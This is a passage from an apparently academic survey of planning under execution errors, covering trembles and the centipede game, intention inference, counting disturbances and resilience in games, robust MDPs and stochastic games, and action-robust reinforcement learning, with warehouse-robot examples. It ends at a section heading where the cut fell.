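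Under this argument, player 2 should take on their first turn because player 1, being rational, would take on the next. But player 2 gets to move only if player 1 has just passed, which a rational player 1 wouldn't do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes trembles as a standard way around this paradox. Player 2 can assume that player 1 meant to take but passed by mistake, and can still expect player 1 to take next time.

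That is reasonable after one pass, but less so after ten. Suppose player 2 initially thinks there is one chance in a million that player 1 is a "passer", who always passes. Otherwise, player 1 intends to take on every turn but slips one time in a hundred. A passer is therefore 100 times as likely to pass on each turn. After three passes, the two explanations are equally likely, and after five, player 1 is 10,000 times as likely to be a passer as to have slipped five times. In Selten's model, the probability of a passer is exactly zero, so player 2 would keep attributing passes to slips no matter how many there were.

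Player 2's best move depends on the explanation. On player 2's first turn, taking earns a payoff of 3. Passing earns 2 if player 1 takes next, but player 2 can get 5 if player 1 passes again. Player 2 should pass if the chance of another pass is above 1/3. The same threshold applies on each of player 2's turns except the last.

### Binmore's criticism and the replies

Ken Binmore made this objection in 1987 and developed it in *Rationality and Backward Induction*. A rational player keeps to the recommended path because of what would happen after leaving it. But leaving it would be irrational, and Binmore argues that the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence when deciding how to respond. A theory of rational play therefore also needs an account of irrational play. Independent trembles are one such account, but they rule out learning anything about a player from a mistake.

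A rational player 1 can exploit what player 2 learns from a pass. Suppose there is a small chance that player 1 is a passer, and that a rational player 1 is certain to take on the first turn. A pass would then prove that player 1 was a passer, so player 2 would pass too, to wait for a larger payoff. But a rational player 1 would then do better to pass on the first turn and take 4 on the second than to take 2 immediately. The NYU notes conclude that a rational player 1 is never certain to take on the first turn if each player has at least two turns, however unlikely passers are.

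Robert Aumann defended backward induction without relying on trembles. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) proves that player 1 takes at once if the players have common knowledge at the start that everyone will choose rationally at every decision they actually reach. *Common knowledge* means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Binmore accepts that such proofs are valid but doubts that they answer the question, because a theory that doesn't cover what would happen after a pass can't explain why passing would be worse than taking.

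Much of the disagreement is about what the phrase "if player 1 were to reach this decision, player 1 would choose rationally" means. Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of rationality in this sense does not imply backward induction, while Aumann proved that it does. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) shows that both are right, because they interpret the "if" differently. *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (Binmore, 2012) argues that Aumann's claim can be justified if one reinterprets what it means to know something.

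People rarely play the way backward induction recommends. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) found that world-class chess players almost never ended a centipede game on the first turn. Many of these players reasoned backwards without a mistake in a different game that tests only that skill, so they may have understood the argument but expected their opponents to continue the game.

Binmore's criticism is much less serious when the player's aims are clear. An engineer who programmed a robot to turn right can reasonably treat a left turn as an error, and the main question is whether it will happen again. But if a forklift driver fails to stop at five crossings in a row, the robot should consider that the driver may not intend to stop.

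### Inferring intentions from noisy actions

An agent can compare the two explanations directly. Suppose it believes that its opponent intends to cooperate with probability p, and that each intended action has a probability ε of coming out as the opposite. If the opponent defects, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the opponent meant to cooperate:

$$\frac{p\varepsilon}{p\varepsilon+(1-p)(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

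Suppose ε = 0.1 and the opponent defects once. An agent that was 95% sure of the opponent's good intentions should put the probability of a slip at 0.68. An agent that was only 80% sure should put it at 0.31.

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent that reasons this way in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs from the earlier tit-for-tat example. The agent knows the error rate and learns how its opponent tends to respond. They compared it with a similar agent that treats every action as intended.

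Mahadew and Shock report that inferring intentions helped consistently against tit-for-tat. But the gain in payoff looks small. In the shorter runs they used to tune the agents, the selected versions differed by at most 0.04 per round at the error rates in the main experiment.

When two copies of the same agent played each other, inferring intentions helped at low error rates and hurt at high ones. The payoffs below also come from the tuning runs. The last column comes from the main experiment and shows the agent's estimate of the chance that a cooperative opponent would keep intending to cooperate for five rounds.

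| Error rate (ε) | Payoff per round, inferring intentions | Payoff per round, taking actions at face value | Chance of five cooperative rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.80 | 2.66 | 0.79 |
| 0.10 | 2.76 | 2.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.15 | 2.36 | 2.51 | 0.26 |

In the main experiment, the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated fell to 0.25 at an error rate of 0.15. At all three error rates, the agents could still attribute up to two defections in five rounds to slips. But slips had led to some retaliation, so each agent faced an opponent that intended to defect. Each inferred this correctly and retaliated in turn.

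The agent's inferences also depend on errors being independent and on a correct value of ε, which Mahadew and Shock supply. They suggest that a future agent could estimate ε while it infers intentions. That wouldn't be enough if a single persistent error made the opponent defect for five rounds. The agent would see more defections than independent errors could explain, and would conclude that a cooperative opponent was hostile. To avoid this, it would have to consider persistent errors as a separate explanation and have some idea of how common they are.

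## Counting disturbances instead of assigning probabilities

An owner who doesn't know how often a robot errs can still count how many errors would destroy it. One error is enough on the short warehouse route, while the long route takes two in a row. Some methods of strategy synthesis choose strategies by this count. They require a list of what can go wrong in each state, but not the probabilities of those events.

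### Moves that something can override

Dallal, Neider and Tabuada (2016) introduced the approach in *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances*, for games without chance, where each move leads to a single state. In a diagram of such a game, each state is a dot and each move is an arrow. Dallal and colleagues add arrows, called *disturbance edges*, from states where the player moves. Play may follow a disturbance edge instead of the arrow the player chose. Beside the loading bay, for example, the ordinary arrow for "forward" leads to the next square, and a disturbance edge leads to the bottom of the bay.

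Anything that overrides a move in this way is a *disturbance*. A disturbance edge can lead to any state, so it can represent a skid or an execution error without the modeller having to decide which it is. Neider and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that fails to grab an object because of a physical effect that nobody fully modelled.

The model makes no assumption about how often disturbances happen or whether one makes another more likely. Neider and colleagues treat them as rare events that the opponent doesn't control. Chung-Hao Huang and colleagues had earlier added similar "error edges" to safety games, but let the opponent decide when to use them.

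### Alice, Bob and Charlie

Neider and colleagues explain their scale of resilience with a story. Donald repeatedly asks his daughter Alice to fetch water from a well in a clay jug. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong. If she sends her brother Bob, Donald may get angry with her, which she can tolerate any finite number of times but not infinitely often. If she sends her younger brother Charlie, he may drop the jug and break it, and even one such accident is a disaster for her.

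| Resilience | What the strategy withstands | Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fails even without disturbances | |
| 1 | Succeeds without disturbances, but one can make it fail | Send Charlie |
| k | Any k − 1 disturbances, but not k | |
| ω | Any finite number of disturbances, but not infinitely many | Send Bob |
| ω + 1 | Infinitely many disturbances | Go herself |

ω (omega) is the usual symbol for the first number after all the finite ones, and ω + 1 is the next. A finite value on this scale is also the strategy's *breaking point*, the smallest number of disturbances that can make it fail. The breaking point is 1 for the short warehouse route and 2 for the long one.

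The resilience of a state is the highest value that any strategy achieves from it. At the start of the warehouse it is 2, because the robot can choose the long route. In a finite game without chance, a finite resilience is smaller than the number of states.

### Computing the most resilient strategy

Dallal and colleagues solved the problem for safety goals. Neider and colleagues extended the solution to many other goals, including the *parity condition*, a standard way to describe jobs that never end. Under this condition, the modeller gives each state a whole number, called its colour, and the player wins if the highest colour that comes up infinitely often is even.

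Suppose a robot has to keep delivering parcels for ever. The modeller can give colour 2 to the packing station, colour 3 to the bottom of the loading bay and colour 1 to everything else. If the robot keeps delivering, the highest recurring colour is 2, so it wins. It loses if it stops delivering, because only colour 1 recurs, or if it falls into the loading bay, because it stays at colour 3. A program can translate a very wide class of goals into parity conditions, though it may have to add memory to the state.

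The algorithm works outwards from failure:

1. It assigns 0 to every state from which the player loses even without disturbances.
2. If a disturbance edge leads from a state to one with value k, it assigns the first state k + 1. This is the *disturbance update*.
3. If the opponent can force play into a state with value k, or if the player can avoid such states only by losing, it assigns k. This is the *risk update*.
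4. It repeats the two updates until nothing changes. If a state qualifies for several values, it gets the lowest.

In the warehouse, the bottom of each drop gets 0. The step beside the loading bay and the recovery steps on the long route get 1, because a disturbance at any of them destroys the robot. The exposed steps on the long route get 2, because a disturbance there leads to a recovery step. The start also gets 2, because the robot can avoid the loading bay but not the exposed steps.

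The risk update makes parity conditions harder than safety goals. If the short route were the only one, a robot that only had to stay safe could sit in its charging station forever. A robot that had to deliver parcels would lose by sitting there, so it would eventually have to pass the loading bay, and the charging station would get the value 1.

From a state that never gets a value, the player can withstand any finite number of disturbances. To find the states from which the player can withstand infinitely many, the algorithm solves a *rigged game*, in which the opponent may use a disturbance edge before each of the player's moves. These are exactly the states from which the player wins the rigged game.

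This requires solving a number of ordinary games proportional to the number of states, and it produces a stationary strategy. For parity conditions, the total running time is quasipolynomial, which is slightly slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. The best known bound for parity games without disturbances is also quasipolynomial, so counting disturbances adds little to the running time.

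Counting also works in pushdown games, which have unlimited memory and can be unsolvable when they involve chance. Neider and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute the resilience of the starting state for safety goals. One could use it to work out how many exceptions a program can tolerate when its procedures call one another. But the algorithm takes triply exponential time, which is too long for all but tiny examples.

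### Adding ordinary chance

Grover and colleagues extended the approach to MDPs and stochastic games. Their model uses known probabilities for ordinary noise but assigns none to the occurrence of disturbances, although the result of a disturbance can be random. The goal is to achieve safety or reachability with a probability above some threshold. Disturbances defeat a strategy if they and the opponent's moves together reduce its chance of success to the threshold or below.

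When chance is involved, disturbances can be counted in more than one way. The *worst-case breaking point* is the smallest number k such that some plan with at most k disturbances per run breaks the strategy, ignoring runs with a total probability of zero. The *expected breaking point* is the smallest average number of disturbances per run that can break the strategy.

For example, suppose a drone is one move away from its target and always arrives if nothing disturbs it. A gust destroys it with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it where it was, so it can try again. The drone survives k gusts with probability (1/2)ᵏ.

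| Required chance of arriving | Worst-case breaking point | Expected breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Above 0.1 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Above 0.001 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Above 0 | No finite number | 2 |

In the first row, one gust leaves the drone a 0.5 chance of arriving, which is still enough, and two leave it 0.25, which is too low. The expected breaking point is lower than two because the gusts needn't occur on every flight. If 30% of flights have no gusts and the rest have one gust after another until the drone crashes, it arrives exactly 30% of the time. A crash takes two gusts on average, so the average over all flights is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

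This game has only three states, so any finite breaking point would be at most 2 without chance, but chance removes that limit. In the last row, a crash takes only two gusts on average, but no fixed number of gusts makes it certain.

In an example by Grover and colleagues, the player must reach a good state with a probability above 0.4. One disturbance can't prevent this, but two can, so the worst-case breaking point is 2. They calculate that the expected breaking point is 1.1 for an opponent that always causes a disturbance in the first state and causes one in the second with probability 0.2.

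Grover and colleagues recommend the expected measure when disturbances are frequent and the worst-case measure when the owner needs a guarantee. The expected measure is easy to misread because it assumes that errors come in the most harmful pattern possible. If the warehouse robot has to arrive with a probability above 0.95, the expected breaking points are 0.05 errors per trip for the short route and 0.1 for the long one, because destroying the robot on one trip in 20 is enough to violate the requirement. On the long route, the most harmful pattern is two errors in a row on those trips and none on the others. A robot that slips independently with probability 1/40 at each exposed step also makes about 0.1 errors per trip on the long route, but it arrives 99.75% of the time.

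### How often disturbances must recur

Some strategies for reaching a goal fail only if disturbances never stop. Suppose a robot has to go down a corridor that takes five moves, and a disturbance on the last move sends it back to the beginning. The robot will get through unless a disturbance hits the last move of every attempt. That is one move in five, so the strategy's *frequency breaking point* is 1/5. If the corridor took two moves, the breaking point would be 1/2, and the robot could withstand more frequent disturbances.

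The frequency measure adds nothing for safety goals, because a strategy fails such a goal as soon as the play enters a bad state, whether or not more disturbances follow.

### Giving the disturbances to the opponent

To compute worst-case breaking points, Grover and colleagues turn the game into an ordinary stochastic game in which the opponent can cause up to k disturbances. Each state s becomes k + 1 states, written (s, i), where i is the number of disturbances left. When the player chooses action a in (s, i), play moves to an extra state (s, i, a). There the opponent either lets the action go ahead, which leaves i unchanged, or causes a disturbance, which lowers i by 1. Once i is 0, every action goes ahead.

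A strategy has a breaking point of k or less exactly when the opponent can break it in this new game. A strategy that withstands the k most harmful disturbances can withstand any k disturbances, so this holds even though real disturbances aren't deliberate.

The new game can be large. If the player moves in 1,000 states, with five actions in each, and k is 10, the new game has up to 66,000 states. A simple tremble adds no states. Grover and colleagues reduce memory use by solving the game for i = 0, then using that solution to solve it for i = 1, and so on.

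The expected breaking point is the lowest average number of disturbances the opponent needs to break the strategy, and it can be computed without a counter. Giving each disturbance a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0 makes this a version of the *stochastic shortest path* problem, which asks how to reach a target with the lowest average total weight when moves have random results. For frequencies, the algorithm finds every region where the opponent can keep play forever and computes the fewest disturbances per move needed to do so.

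| Breaking point | Evaluating a given strategy | Finding the most resilient strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, number | Polynomial time | As hard as stochastic shortest path games |
| Expected, frequency | Polynomial time | As hard as stochastic shortest path games |
| Worst-case, number | Polynomial space | Polynomial space |
| Worst-case, frequency | Polynomial time | NP |

The middle column is for stationary strategies that don't randomise. An algorithm that uses polynomial space needs a reasonable amount of memory but may take exponential time. Here, evaluating a strategy takes time polynomial in the size of the game and in k, so the running time becomes a problem only if the breaking point is very large. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. For stochastic shortest path games, current methods only approximate the answer. Grover and colleagues report no experiments,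 so it isn't clear how large a game their algorithms can handle in practice.

### When a strategy needs memory

Suppose a robot has to withstand one disturbance per trip. It should avoid the loading bay until the disturbance has happened, and then it can safely take a shortcut past the bay. A stationary strategy can't include this change, because it depends only on where the robot is.

Grover and colleagues give an example in which a strategy that counts disturbances has a worst-case breaking point of 2 and no stationary strategy does as well. The opponent may need to count too. In another of their examples, three disturbances are enough to break a strategy, but only if the opponent leaves the player's move alone in one particular state while it still has all three left, and disturbs the move there after using one elsewhere. They prove that neither side needs any memory beyond a count of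 the remaining disturbances.

With the expected measure, stationary strategies are generally enough, but they may need to randomise. If only an unlimited series of disturbances can break a strategy, the opponent's best plan is also stationary.

To count disturbances, the robot must detect when one has happened. Neider and colleagues point out that in a game without chance, it can do this by comparing its current state with the one its move should have led to. This may not work on a wet floor, because an ordinary skid and a faulty wheel can leave the robot on the same square.

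### Spilled water

Robots move through continuous space, which has too many possible moves to draw an arrow for each. *Resilient Abstraction-Based Controller Design* (Samuel, Mallik and colleagues, 2020) applies the method of Neider and colleagues to such systems by dividing the space into small cells.

Samuel and colleagues open with the example of a robot that serves coffee in an office where someone sometimes spills water. If the planner assumes that the floor may be wet everywhere and all the time, no strategy can guarantee that the coffee arrives. If the planner ignores water, the robot may pass too close to a door frame and hit it. They therefore use two ranges of disturbance, a narrow one that is always present and a wider one for occasional spikes. A program works out which cells the robot could enter under each range. If the robot could enter a cell only because of a spike, the program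 adds a disturbance edge to that cell.

In one test, a simulated robot could reach its target through a narrow passage or a wide one. Normal disturbances changed its velocity by at most 0.05 in each direction. An ordinary planner chose the narrow passage because it was shorter. The resilient planner chose the wide one, whether disturbances could spike to 0.5 or to 2. The ordinary planner took 24 minutes to compute its strategy. The resilient planner took 49 minutes with spikes of up to 2 and more than seven hours with spikes of up to 0.5.

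Another test shows the practical difference between the two infinite values on the resilience scale. The robot could complete its job either by entering the left-hand target and staying there for ever, or by visiting the right-hand target again and again. It can still succeed however often it is knocked out of the right-hand target, because it can go back, but it fails if it is knocked out of the left-hand target infinitely often. When the left-hand target was large, the robot could stay far enough inside to be safe, and it went to whichever target was closer. When Samuel and colleagues made the left-hand target smaller, the robot chose the right-hand one from every starting point.

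Samuel and colleagues accept that a planner with probabilities might behave much like theirs, but they give two reasons for avoiding probabilities. The first, a familiar one, is that a probabilistic model of the disturbances is often difficult to obtain. The second is that a success probability doesn't show whether the strategy is certain to succeed when no large disturbance occurs. That is true, but a planner with probabilities can easily check this by recalculating with the probability of large disturbances set to zero.

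Generating the edges automatically saves a lot of work, but the engineer still has to choose the size of the spikes, and the results depend on it. The cells had 16 different resilience values with spikes of up to 0.5, but only three with spikes of up to 2, because it took fewer spikes to push the robot into an obstacle. Every spike within the chosen range counts as one disturbance, whether its size is 0.06 or 2.

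### Do probabilities hide fragility?

Grover and colleagues argue that probabilistic models "mask the fragility of decisions" by averaging, while fully adversarial models are too pessimistic and can needlessly rule out efficient routes.

They are right about fully adversarial models. An opponent that could cause errors at will would destroy the robot on both warehouse routes, so a planner that assumed such an opponent would have no reason to prefer either. Limiting the opponent is enough to solve this problem. Yu and colleagues allowed the person at the table only K moves, and Grover and colleagues construct a game in which the opponent can cause at most k disturbances.

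The claim about probabilities is only partly right. A robot might arrive 99% of the time because it rarely errs but a single error is fatal, or because it errs more often and usually recovers. An engineer would want to know which, since a fence would help in the first case and better recovery in the second. The overall success probability is the same in both cases, but the breaking point differs. However, a planner that solves the MDP also computes the chance of success from every state. These values show that an error beside the loading bay lowers the chance to zero, while an error at an exposed step on the long route hardly changes it.

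Counting can hide danger too, because the breaking point doesn't depend on how many opportunities there are for things to go wrong. The long route would still have a breaking point of 2 if it had 400 exposed steps instead of four. With independent errors at a rate of 0.01, the robot would then arrive with probability

$$(1-0.01^2)^{400}\approx 0.961,$$

so the owner would lose about 392 robots in 10,000 trips, compared with 100 on the short route. At this error rate, the short route becomes safer once the long one has more than about 100 exposed steps.

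Neider and colleagues describe a similar problem in a game where the player can wait in a safe state for as long as it likes but must keep returning to a state where one disturbance is fatal. Every strategy that keeps returning has the same resilience, whether it returns at every opportunity or once in a thousand moves. Rarer visits are clearly better, but no strategy is best, because the player can always wait longer.

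### What a preference for higher breaking points assumes

A breaking point of 2 guarantees that the robot withstands any single disturbance on the list, whatever the probabilities. But choosing the long route because 2 is greater than 1 assumes something about those probabilities.

Suppose that errors are independent, that each has the same small probability ε, and that the game has no other source of chance and a limited number of moves. A strategy with breaking point k then fails with a probability of about

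$$C\,\varepsilon^{k},$$

where C is the number of different combinations of k errors that are fatal. This is ε for the short route and 4ε² for the long one. When ε is small enough, the exponent matters more than C, so the strategy with the higher breaking point is safer. The models of learning populations relied on the same reasoning when they compared 40 simultaneous mistakes with 61.

The comparison can fail when errors aren't independent. If half of all slips lead to a second error, the long route is more dangerous, but its breaking point is still 2 and the short route's is still 1. An owner who chose by counting would therefore take the long route and couldn't detect the mistake from the count.

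Counting disturbances can also fail when some disturbances are much more likely than others. Suppose the robot slows down beside the loading bay, so that a wrong move there has a probability of one in 10,000, while a wrong move on the slopes has a probability of one in ten. The robot is then lost about once in 10,000 trips on the short route and about once in 25 on the long one.

Grover and colleagues count all disturbances equally, partly because earlier work did so and partly because assigning different weights requires detailed knowledge of the system. They suggest that their method could be extended by giving each disturbance a weight and adding up the weights instead of counting. For independent events, a natural weight is the number of zeros in the odds, so an event with a probability of one in ten has weight 1 and one with a probability of one in 10,000 has weight 4. Breaking the short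 route would then require disturbances with a total weight of 4, compared with 2 for the long route, so the short route would correctly rank higher. But the engineer needs at least a rough idea of the probabilities to choose these weights.

### Which disturbances to include

The modeller also has to decide which disturbances to include in the game. If a strong gust could blow the robot from an exposed step straight over the drop, the long route's breaking point would fall from 2 to 1, even if such a gust came only once in a thousand years. In a model with probabilities, adding an event this rare would hardly change the result for a single trip.

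If the modeller includes every conceivable accident, most strategies will have a breaking point of 1, because the roof could fall in on either route. To get a useful answer, the modeller has to leave out events too unlikely to worry about. This again requires a judgement about probabilities, although a much rougher one than a full error distribution. The guarantee covers only the disturbances on the list, so leaving out one that does happen is dangerous. Neider and colleagues left guidelines for building such models to future research.

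Rough judgements are often good enough. An engineer may be confident that gusts happen and that roofs don't fall in, but be unable to assign a probability to either. Counting disturbances is most useful in such cases, especially if the engineer has reason to think that one disturbance doesn't lead to another. Counting can also show where a single error would be fatal, so the owner can put up a fence there before anyone has measured an error rate.

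But the owner can't work out from a breaking point how many robots to expect to lose. At a slip rate of 0.01, losses on the long route can vary about a hundredfold depending on how persistent errors are, while the route's breaking point stays at 2. To budget for replacements, or to decide whether a safer route is worth a half-percent penalty, the owner needs at least a range for the error probabilities.

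## Using ranges of error probabilities

An owner may not know whether a robot errs once in a hundred moves or once in a thousand, but may still be confident that it errs no more than twice in a hundred. The planner can then replace the single error distribution with an *uncertainty set*, a set of distributions assumed to contain the true one. *Robust* planning means choosing the strategy whose worst result over the set is best.

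Suppose the warehouse robot slips at an exposed step with probability ε of at most 0.02. The short route then succeeds with probability at least 0.98. The long route succeeds with probability (1 − ερ)⁴, so its worst case also depends on the highest possible value of ρ, the probability that a slip leads to a failed recovery.

| Limit on ε | Limit on ρ | Worst case, short route | Worst case, long route |
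|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.984 |
| 0.002 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.992 |

If ρ could be anything up to 1, the short route is the robust choice, and lowering the limit on ε to 0.002 doesn't change that. Lowering the limit on ρ to 0.2 makes the long route the robust choice, because it is safer whenever ρ is below about 0.25.

### Planning against nature

One can imagine an opponent, usually called *nature*, who sees the player's strategy and then picks the most harmful distribution in the uncertainty set. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) describes a *robust MDP* as a zero-sum game of this kind. The set often comes from data, with a confidence interval around each estimated probability. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, the chosen strategy has at least a 95% chance of doing no worse than its calculated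 worst case.

Let U(s, a) be the set of possible error distributions when the robot intends action a in state s. As before, f(s, a′) is the state that follows if the robot carries out a′, and V(s) is now the best guaranteed chance of success. The *robust Bellman equation* is

$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{q\in U(s,a)}\;\sum_{a'}q(a')\,V(f(s,a')).$$

The only change from the ordinary equation is the minimum over q. In the earlier example, a robot arm's chance of finishing an arch was 0.95 if it put the blue block where it intended, 0.90 if it put that block at location 3, and 0.50 if it moved the red block instead. Suppose the arm carries out its intention at least 85% of the time, uses location 3 at most 8% of the time, and moves the red block at most 10% of the time. Nature first gives the red block its full 0.10. The intended action must keep 0.85, which leaves 0.05 for location 3. The action is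 therefore worth

$$0.85\times0.95+0.05\times0.90+0.10\times0.50\approx0.90,$$

compared with 0.92 for the original probabilities. The set-valued transitions that Yu and colleagues used for human interference are an extreme case, in which nature can give all the probability to the worst state in a set.

This equation assumes that nature chooses separately for each state and intended action. The assumption is called *rectangularity*, because each coordinate of a point in a rectangle can take any value in its range, whatever the other coordinate is. With discounted rewards, it guarantees that value iteration converges and that some stationary, non-randomised strategy is best from every state.

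In a weaker version, nature still chooses separately in each state, but makes one choice for all the player's actions. The player may then have to randomise. Grand-Clément relates the stronger version to a turn-based stochastic game, in which nature responds to the player's action, and the weaker one to a stochastic game with simultaneous moves.

Without any such assumption, even finding the worst case for a given strategy can be NP-hard. In one proof, a token moves between towns, and the player earns a reward only when the token is in the starting town. The transition probabilities into each town must add up to 1, which links nature's choices in different towns. Nature minimizes the player's reward by keeping the token away from the starting town as long as possible, on a tour that visits every other town once before returning. Computing the worst case therefore shows whether the map has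 such a tour, and deciding that is NP-hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that the updates that make value iteration converge don't exist for non-rectangular sets.

### When separate choices are too cautious

Assuming rectangularity can allow combinations of errors that could never happen together. Suppose a bent wheel always pulls the robot to the same side when it errs, but the owner doesn't know which side. Two of the slopes on the long route are on the left and two are on the right, so only two are dangerous for this robot. If ε is 0.02 and ρ is 0.4, the robot arrives with probability (1 − 0.008)² ≈ 0.984, whichever way the wheel is bent.

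A rectangular set allows the wheel to be bent to the left beside the left-hand slopes and to the right beside the right-hand ones. All four slopes are then dangerous, and the calculated worst case for the long route is (1 − 0.008)⁴ ≈ 0.968. The planner would therefore choose the short route, which guarantees 0.98, although the long route is safer. In Grand-Clément's more abstract example, the same unknown parameter affects two states, and its worst value is 1 in one state and 0 in the other.

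Some less restrictive sets still allow planning one state at a time. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that a robust Bellman equation also holds for *r-rectangular* sets, in which a few uncertain factors can each affect many states.

Robust planning can also miss opportunities to learn. Suppose a robot's steering may be wired backwards, and its owner considers only two possibilities, that "left" always turns the robot left or that it always turns it right. A stationary strategy can't guarantee the correct turn more than half the time, but a robot that remembers the result of its first turn can guess once and be right from then on. Grand-Clément uses an equivalent example to show that the best robust strategy may need memory.

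If the set also includes every mixture of the two possibilities, nature can choose steering that turns at random, and the robot has nothing to learn. A stationary strategy is then optimal again, but it guarantees the correct turn only half the time. Many algorithms assume sets that include all such mixtures.

### Games with uncertain data

Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011), in *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*, extend robust planning to several players. No player knows the exact rewards or transition probabilities, but all of them know the uncertainty sets for these values. Each player plans for the worst case within those sets and expects the others to do the same, but does not assume the worst about the others' strategies.

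With the other players' strategies fixed, and with rewards in place of the costs that Kardeş and colleagues use, player i's value in state s is

$$v_i(s)=\max_x\;\min_{r,\,p}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\beta)\,r_i+\beta\sum_t p(t)\,v_i(t)\Big].$$

Here x gives the player's probability of choosing each action in state s, and the minimum is over all rewards and transition probabilities possible in that state. In a *robust equilibrium*, every player's strategy achieves this maximum in every state.

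Kardeş and colleagues prove that every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions has such an equilibrium in stationary strategies if the uncertainty sets are closed and bounded. When the other players' strategies are fixed, each player faces a robust MDP, which has a unique value in each state. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to prove that perfect equilibria exist, then gives one strategy for each player such that each is a best reply to the others. It isn't known whether players could do better with strategies that depend on the history of play.

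The paper gives several reasons for avoiding a single distribution. Data may be scarce or contain measurement errors, and players may not carry out their decisions precisely. Experts may find it easier to give a range than to assign a probability to every value in it. Equilibria can also be sensitive to small changes in the data.

Its main example is a computer network in which a router admits data packets and a service provider processes them. The provider can aim to process a packet every 11 seconds or every 20 seconds, but the actual time may differ from the intended time, which is a kind of execution error. The router makes a net payment to the provider, so the game is zero-sum.

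The worst case for the router is slow service, which lets packets pile up, while the worst case for the provider is fast service, which empties the queue and reduces its income. If the actual time is within one second of the intended one, the provider's expected income is at least 1,185 and the router's expected payment is at most 1,192. If it can differ by nine seconds, the figures are 1,169 and 1,233. The two worst-case estimates no longer match, even though the router's payment is always the provider's income.

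In simulations, robust strategies gave about the same average payment as ordinary equilibrium strategies, but the standard deviation was 2% to 14% lower. The reduction was 14% for the second-widest range of service times but only 6% for the widest. Kardeş and colleagues warn that wide ranges can make players too cautious.

Parilina and Zaccour (2025), in *Robust dynamic games played over event trees*, study games in which players know what might happen at each stage but not the probabilities, which their actions don't affect. In their example, three countries choose how much to pollute, and nature absorbs either 10% or 45% of the accumulated pollution at each stage. Because the probabilities can take any value, planning for the worst case means assuming 10% absorption at every stage.

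When each country plans for itself, the three countries' total payoff ranges from 996 to 1,567, depending on how much pollution nature absorbs. When they plan together, it ranges only from 2,229 to 2,353, so cooperation raises the total and makes it less sensitive to the unknown absorption rate. Parilina and Zaccour give robust Bellman equations that any equilibrium must satisfy, but they don't prove that an equilibrium always exists.

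### Known error rates with the worst possible errors

A planner may know roughly how often a robot errs but not what it does when it errs. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, assume that an adversary takes over each decision with a known probability α and picks the worst available action. If Q(s, a) is the value of actually carrying out action a in state s, then

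$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_a Q(s,a).$$

The player and the adversary never act at the same time, so neither needs to randomise. The model is a robust MDP whose rectangular set contains every error distribution that gives the intended action a probability of at least 1 − α. In a second version, the adversary slightly alters every action instead of occasionally replacing one, and the player may have to randomise.

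Tessler and colleagues trained neural networks to control simulated robots while a second network acted as an adversary. They first tried five values of α, from 0.01 to 0.2, on a one-legged hopping robot. In tests without an adversary but with body weights not used in training, the robot did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. They then used α = 0.1 for other robots. In most tasks, training against the adversary improved performance even when nothing disturbed the robot. On a pole-balancing task, adversarial training did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the adversary was too strong.

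The authors consider it a major advantage that a user has to supply only α, rather than an uncertainty set. But they chose α by testing which value worked well, not by measuring how often a robot errs. Their results are therefore evidence that the training method can make robots more robust, but they don't show that α accurately estimates a robot's error rate.

The adversary also chooses which errors happen but not when they happen. With α = 0.02, the model gives the long warehouse route a success probability of (1 − 0.02²)⁴ ≈ 0.998 and the short route 0.98. It therefore ranks the long route higher even for a robot whose errors always come in pairs.

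Richard Klima and colleagues applied the same idea to rare failures and attacks. They modified *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action by trial and error. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will choose the best action in the next state. Their version gives that action a weight of 1 − κ and the worst action a weight of κ, where κ is the assumed probability of losing control. The agent can therefore learn to allow for attacks without experiencing one.

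In *Towards learning to best respond when losing control*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2018) tested this on a six-by-six grid with puddles. Two agents steered one robot together, losing 1 point per move and 1,000 for entering a puddle. Ordinary Q-learning found a six-move path. With κ = 0.01, the agents found another six-move path farther from the puddles, and with κ = 0.1 they took a safer eight-move path. The small chance of an error at κ = 0.01 broke the tie between the two six-move paths, much as Selten's trembles break ties between strategies.

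They also tested what happens if κ, the assumed attack rate, is wrong. When the agents could communicate, training with κ = 0.01 beat the standard algorithms for attack rates up to 0.05, five times the assumed rate. Training with κ = 0.1 beat them for attack rates from 0.1 to 0.2, the highest rate tested, so a rough estimate was good enough in this small world.

A year later, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, proved that the learned values converge to the best robust values for any fixed κ, and to the ordinary optimal values if κ shrinks to zero during learning. In a new puddle world with a smaller penalty, their version of Q-learning did best at every attack rate from 0.001 to 0.2. On a simpler grid beside a cliff, with fewer safe paths, an existing algorithm sometimes did about as well.

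Researchers have continued to train robots against adversaries. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), which cites Tessler and colleagues, adds this training after a robot has learned from recorded data.

### Choosing and justifying a limit

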